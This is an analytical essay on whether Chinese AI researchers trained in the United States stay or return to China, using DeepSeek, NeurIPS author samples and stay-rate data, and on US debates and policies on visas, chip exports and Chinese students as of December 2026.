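Even if China now keeps more than two-thirds of its top AI graduates, most Chinese researchers in America aren't leaving. Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the first MacroPolo study, and Sophie Zhuang went back to its sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Exactly 100 of them were Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions. In late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries.

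Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. With a sample of only 100, the true share who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%.

The two findings are consistent because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already settled in the United States, while the conference counts include everyone who has entered the field since. Suppose that 100 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 50 in China. Over six years, ten of the hundred return to China, 200 new researchers start their careers in China, and another 50 go to the United States. China has gained 210 researchers, only ten of them from the United States. Its share of the total has risen from a third to 65%, close to the real increase, even though 90 of the original hundred stayed in the United States.

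Older statistics also suggest that people who train in America tend to remain. Nine in ten Chinese nationals who finished AI doctorates at US universities through 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that for science and engineering as a whole, the share staying five years has fallen from over 90% for those who graduated in the early 2000s to about 83% as of 2023.

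The 2023 figure is a five-year rate, so it describes people who graduated around 2018, and nobody can calculate the rate for the class of 2025 until 2030. Recent graduates are probably returning to China more often. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees were back in China in 2019, and 28% in 2025. The 2025 share is well above the 10% in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, which left out anyone who went home before 2019 or came to America afterwards. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because The Economist also counted people with degrees from other countries, such as Britain and Singapore.

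Some of the 87 may also leave later. Tech Buzz China's data suggest that people who return tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorates, and six members of the group were still doctoral students or postdocs.

### Chinese-educated staff in American laboratories

American AI depends heavily on people with first degrees from China. The Economist found that about 35% of NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree, as many as had an American one. That would be a slight fall from MacroPolo's 38% for 2022. Ma and Yang instead found a rise of four percentage points over the same period, but the share is more than a third on either account.

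The evidence from inside companies is patchier. In June 2025 Meta announced the researchers for its new "superintelligence lab", and according to a leaked list, half of them were from China. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Meta's list was a small group of hand-picked researchers, whereas OpenAI's credits included people in marketing, design and management. The share among OpenAI's researchers is therefore likely to be above 15%.

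He Kaiming's career shows how hard it can be to say which country trained a researcher. He was educated entirely in China, first at Tsinghua and then in Hong Kong, where he took his doctorate. He then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a way of building very deep neural networks that almost every generative model now draws on. 凤凰网 reports that their paper is the most cited of this century, by the journal *Nature*'s count. He is now a tenured professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

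The third claim, that the United States can do without Chinese researchers, is therefore the weakest of the three. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that they do between a quarter and a third of American AI research. American companies could replace some of them, and over a decade perhaps most of them. But DeepSeek's success with local graduates has no bearing on how quickly that could happen, because it doesn't add to the supply of researchers in the United States.

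### The people who went back

Press coverage of Chinese scientists leaving the United States has grown much faster than the evidence about AI researchers. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in which the number of scientists moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Those figures cover all fields and all the countries the scientists moved from. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) is similarly broad, and includes a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first plant-identification app.

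Prominent AI researchers have also moved to China, including Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher who left to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. Money probably doesn't explain many of these moves. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that pay packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those in China. Lee pointed to the barriers to promotion that many Chinese staff face in America and to the amount of frontier research now done in China. Recent returnees told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours.

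Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, reports that a growing number of AI researchers are returning to China, and offers DeepSeek as proof that elite Chinese researchers don't have to work for American companies to succeed. This is a more careful claim than saying China no longer needs US-trained talent, because it concerns where researchers can work rather than where they trained. It could also persuade researchers trained in the United States to return.

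Counting returnees also understates their influence. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. The professors will train the next generation of "domestically trained" researchers. Lee argued that people who move bring tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking, that newcomers can't easily learn from papers.

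Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, is the best counterexample to the claim that DeepSeek proves Chinese laboratories don't need US-trained people. He finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and took a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known researchers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China, which overtook DeepSeek in October 2026. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups build on its Kimi models.

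Timing alone may explain this. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that when Yang left for Pittsburgh, China had very few places to work at the forefront of AI, but that by 2025 it had plenty. The people now old enough to run a laboratory chose their graduate schools about a decade ago, when America was the obvious choice for an ambitious student. A student as talented as Yang who graduated from Tsinghua this year could reasonably stay in China, and might learn just as much there. But that student won't be running a company for some years, and for now several of the people leading Chinese AI trained partly in the United States.

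## What Americans concluded about visas and students

On 8 April 2025 a US House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Representative Lofgren (2025), the senior Democrat on the science committee, told it that V3 and R1 had alerted many Americans to the threat to their country's lead in AI. By then people in Washington were drawing opposite lessons about students. Some wanted the United States to recruit and keep more foreign researchers, since DeepSeek showed that talented people had good alternatives. Others wanted American universities to stop training people who might later work for a Chinese rival.

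### Recruiting more

In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (May 2025), Zegart and Johnston drew policy advice from their study of DeepSeek's authors. They called the company's success an early warning that America's talent advantage was shrinking, and said that export controls and spending on computing couldn't fully deal with it. They recommended that the United States compete "much more aggressively" for the best people from everywhere and improve mathematics and science teaching in its schools, but did not say which visas to change.

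Their advice doesn't depend on the uncertain count of who returned to China. If more than half of DeepSeek's researchers never left China, then people can clearly become good researchers without going to America. But that doesn't show that a friendlier visa policy would have attracted any of them, since some people prefer to stay near home. School reform would be slow to produce researchers, because a child who starts first grade this year will finish a doctorate in the late 2040s.

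The two researchers' 2026 update on DeepSeek held that visa curbs or export controls alone could no longer close the talent gap with China, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*. In September they published a broader report on American science and engineering, the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026). In it they warn that America's advantages over China in developing, attracting and keeping scientists and engineers are narrowing rapidly. They argue that people are harder to develop, stockpile or replace than chips and data centers, yet nobody measures national talent nearly as systematically. Their case for immigration rests on national security, so it appeals to the same worry that motivates China hawks.

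The Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan group that works on innovation policy, made a similar argument at the April hearing. Its director of emerging technology policy named talent as one of three areas for federal action after DeepSeek, along with research funding and energy.

Simon (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, written for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint. He thinks Americans spend too much time asking whether their universities trained China's scientists and too little asking what America got in return, though he agrees that China benefits. He describes a "capture effect", in which American universities attract able students, who do much of the laboratory work and help teach undergraduates while they study. Most of those who finish doctorates then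 spend their best years working for American employers. More than 750,000 college-educated workers of Chinese origin live in the United States, most of them in scientific and technical jobs. Replacing that labor would take a lot of new money, and Simon sees little sign of anyone spending it.

Simon's policy of "smart openness" would keep education and basic research open by default, with tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas that have both civilian and military uses. But AI fits that description rather well, so a hawk could accept Simon's principle, declare all advanced AI research sensitive, and exclude every Chinese doctoral student in the field.

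Not everyone in this camp wants more immigration in general. In the Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* (2026), the economist Paola Sapienza welcomed a fall of more than 80% in Border Patrol encounters at the Mexican border, but objected that officials were rewriting the rules for recruiting scientists and engineers with far less public attention. Reason's *The Real Cost of Turning Away Foreign Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that discouraging a third of international science and engineering graduates would leave the American economy 0.7% to 1.3% smaller. The estimate covers all nationalities and technical fields, so it is weak evidence about AI or China in particular. In *America's Competitive Advantage Depends on Retaining Scientific Talent* (2026), Long adds that visas aren't enough, because scientists also leave when they can't count on research grants.

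### Keeping Chinese students out

Restrictionists care more about the minority of DeepSeek's researchers who spent time in America. In March 2025 Representative Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Stop CCP VISAs Act, which would end student visas for all Chinese nationals, citing espionage and stolen technology. The same month John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to several universities that the student visa system "has become a Trojan horse for Beijing". On 28 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", and would examine new applicants more closely.

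DeepSeek plays a surprisingly small part in this case. The Select Committee published a report on the company in April 2025, but its main charges concerned data and copying. According to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), the committee objected that DeepSeek sends user data through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a telecom company that the United States has banned. Citing testimony from OpenAI, the committee also claimed that DeepSeek had probably used "unlawful" distillation, training its models on the outputs of someone else's models.

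If that is true, the staff's education explains less of DeepSeek's success than either side thinks. But training on another model's answers can't explain all of that success, because it can improve a model's answers but doesn't produce a new design such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

The Center for Immigration Studies, a Washington group that wants less immigration, made another argument for restrictions, unrelated to China's abilities. It said in August 2026 that limiting visas for Chinese students would "greatly benefit American students and national security". In reply, the Global Times editorial *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026) accused the group of using security as a pretext for discrimination.

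American students will benefit only if universities keep the places open once foreign students are gone, and some won't. The University of North Texas plans to close or merge about 70 academic programs because it has fewer international students, according to 中国侨网's *美国高校国际学生人数持续下降* (2026).

Many hawks would restrict only certain people. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in 2020 and President Biden kept, can bar Chinese graduate students and researchers who have ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian research to military use. 知识分子's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026) reports that the United States has since refused visas to applicants from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The Select Committee has also targeted research funding. Its September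 2025 report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, accused the Defense Department of failing to protect the research it funds.

A narrow rule keeps out far fewer students than Moore's bill would. But it too adds to the number of domestically trained researchers in China, because many students denied visas will do their doctorates at home.

In January 2025, nine days after the release of R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would, among other things, stop American companies from doing AI research in China, which visa rules cannot do. Several of the people who taught DeepSeek's researchers had worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, so the bill addresses one route by which American know-how reached the company, though it comes too late to affect what those people learned there.

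President Trump has supported both restricting and admitting Chinese students. In August 2025, three months after Rubio's announcement, he said the United States would let in 600,000 of them, more than twice as many as were already in the country.

### What technology executives wanted

The executives who talked about DeepSeek's researchers were mostly arguing about chips. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the newsletter Stratechery in May 2025 that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, that America could not stop them from advancing, and that DeepSeek had done excellent work. He concluded that Washington should let American companies sell to them. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this, having said a month earlier that new limits on selling its H20 chip in China would cost it up to $5.5 billion in writedowns.

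Huang's figure is about right if it refers to where top researchers earned their undergraduate degrees. But many of those researchers work for Huang's American customers, so a ban on selling chips to China doesn't affect them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had a similar opinion of DeepSeek's staff but reached the opposite conclusion. In a January 2025 essay, he described them as smart, curious researchers and argued that the company's success made controls on chip exports more important. The reasoning is that building a leading model takes both talent and computing power, so if America can't limit China's talent, it has more reason to limit the chips. Anthropic has an interest in these controls because it competes with DeepSeek and doesn't sell chips.

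In 2026 Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, shared a chart from The Economist in which the share of Chinese students returning home had climbed to about 90%, and called it a "Massive policy failure." Cloudflare hires engineers, so it would gain from a larger supply of them. TOP创新区研究院's *两个数字都是真的* (2026) quotes the remark and explains what is wrong with the chart. The figures come from China's education ministry, which counted 570,600 people leaving to study abroad in 2025 and 535,600 coming back. That gives a ratio of 94%, but most of the people who came back in 2025 had left several years earlier. More importantly, the figures cover students of every subject and level, in every country. Most of them are not the people Prince was worried about, because Chinese scientists and engineers with American doctorates usually stay in the United States.

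### What exclusion would cost each side

If the United States refused the next 100 Chinese students who wanted to take science or engineering doctorates there, and they would have behaved like the graduates of 2017 to 2019, it would lose 83 researchers who would still have been in the country about five years after finishing. It would deny China at most 17 researchers with American training. That would be a good trade only if each person who went back was worth almost five times as much to China as each person who stayed was worth to the United States. This comparison still favors the policy too much, because many of the 100 would study in China instead, and China would end up with more researchers than before, though perhaps less well trained ones.

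The conference data also suggest that a lasting ban would threaten a much larger share of the AI workforce in America than in China. People with Chinese first degrees are more than a third of the top AI researchers in America, while returnees are at most a sixth of those in China. A ban would take years to have much effect in either country, because it would apply only to new arrivals.

So DeepSeek's example weakens the case for excluding Chinese students in one respect, because a ban slows China down less as China gets better at training its own people. America also has less leverage. The threat to close its universities to Chinese students was serious when ambitious students had nowhere else to go. It is less serious now, and carrying it out would leave the government with nothing further to threaten.

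The advocates have a similar problem, because Chinese laboratories have so many graduates to choose from that losing another thousand to America would hardly affect them. Recruiting those graduates could still help American laboratories a lot, and that seems to me reason enough to do it. But it is unlikely to hold China back much unless the thousand include the few dozen people at the very top.

The hawks have a good reply to head counts, which is that a few people can take home most of what matters. Nearly 10,000 scientists moved to China from abroad between 2004 and 2022, more than half of them from the United States, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers in elite journals with an author based in China rose from about 4% to 27%. China was also spending far more on research in those years, so the returnees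 don't account for all of that increase. But Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, may well have been worth more to Chinese AI than five ordinary researchers were to American AI.

When Yang applied to Carnegie Mellon, nobody could have known that he would later leave America. A ban broad enough to exclude him would also have excluded the much larger number of Chinese researchers who came to America and stayed.

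Stay-rate figures don't capture espionage, because they count someone who stays in California for 20 years as a success even if he is copying files the whole time. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with stealing its AI secrets while secretly working with companies in China. Simon accepts that such theft is a real risk.

But a ban on students is a clumsy way to prevent it. University researchers publish most of what they find, and the most valuable secrets in AI are now inside companies. Better security at those companies would protect them against employees of any nationality, and closer screening of people with access to the most sensitive work would turn away far fewer researchers than a student ban. The hawks have a much stronger case for rules about particular laboratories and military institutions than for rules about everyone with a Chinese passport.

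### Where policy stands in December 2026

The United States still admits Chinese students, but far fewer than it used to. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026) gives the Institute of International Education's latest annual count, which includes people working on temporary permits after their degrees.

| Chinese students in the US | 2019/20 | 2025/26 | Change |
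|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 373,000 | 254,458 | −32% |
| Undergraduates | about 148,000 | 74,594 | −50% |
| Graduate students | about 137,000 | 114,043 | −17% |

Most of this decline came before DeepSeek became famous and before Rubio's announcement. Undergraduate numbers have dropped much faster than graduate numbers, and graduate students are the ones who do AI research.

Between May and August 2025, when most students apply, the State Department issued 40,034 of the main student visas to Chinese nationals, 34% fewer than a year earlier, according to 财新's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026). The drop for Chinese students is close to half only when compared with the average of the previous nine years, excluding 2020, despite the headline of the conservative College Fix's *Indian, Chinese student visas cut in half under Trump* (2026). Rubio's "critical fields" policy continues as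 closer screening of Chinese applicants, and all applicants must now make their social media accounts public. Congress has not passed Moore's bill.

Foreign students can normally stay in the United States for as long as their course lasts. In July 2026 the administration made one of its bigger changes, issuing a rule that limited them to four years. It defended the rule as a measure against visa fraud and for national security (Quaggin, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, 2026). Doctorates often take five or six years, so many researchers would have had to apply for more time halfway through their work. A federal judge blocked the rule nationwide on 14 September, before it took effect, and the lawsuit continues (中国侨网, *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国*, 2026).

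The main dispute is now over permission to work after a degree. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign graduates work in their field for a year, or for up to three years if they studied science or engineering. OPT had 61,545 Chinese participants in 2025/26. Many graduates then move to an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first OPT application and another $30,000 for an extension. Few universities are likely to pay the combined $100,000 often, since the graduate would be working for another employer.

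*抵达美国的国际学生人数骤降令科学家担忧* (许, 2026) reports that more than 2,200 scientists, including 31 Nobel laureates, signed a comment opposing the plan. It also reports that judges have already suspended the fee. This seems to confuse the fee with the four-year limit, since 中国侨网 still described the fee as a proposal on 4 December.

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions, for twelve months unless he extended it. The government later said that the charge would not apply to people already in the country who switch from a student visa, so it falls mainly on employers who hire from abroad. A laboratory in San Francisco could hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford who was on a student visa without paying it, but would owe $100,000 for an equally good graduate of Tsinghua who was still in Beijing. This is an odd policy for a government worried about DeepSeek, because it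 raises the cost of hiring the kind of person who works there.

The newest figures cover students of all nationalities. In fall 2026, more than 800 American colleges reported 15% fewer new international students than a year earlier, and 15% fewer international graduate students in total. The colleges blamed visa and entry restrictions, rising costs and more active recruitment by other countries.

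The number of doctoral students rose by 3% in 2025/26, while the number of master's students fell by 22%. But a doctorate takes so long that the doctoral total mostly reflects people who arrived years ago. Xu reports that international applications to doctoral programs at 55 leading research universities fell by 21% between 2025 and 2026. Visas are only one cause of smaller classes. At MIT, new federal research funding fell by more than 20% in a year, and the incoming graduate class is nearly 20% smaller than in 2024. Most of the loss to laboratories will come around 2030, when the missing students would have been finishing their doctorates.
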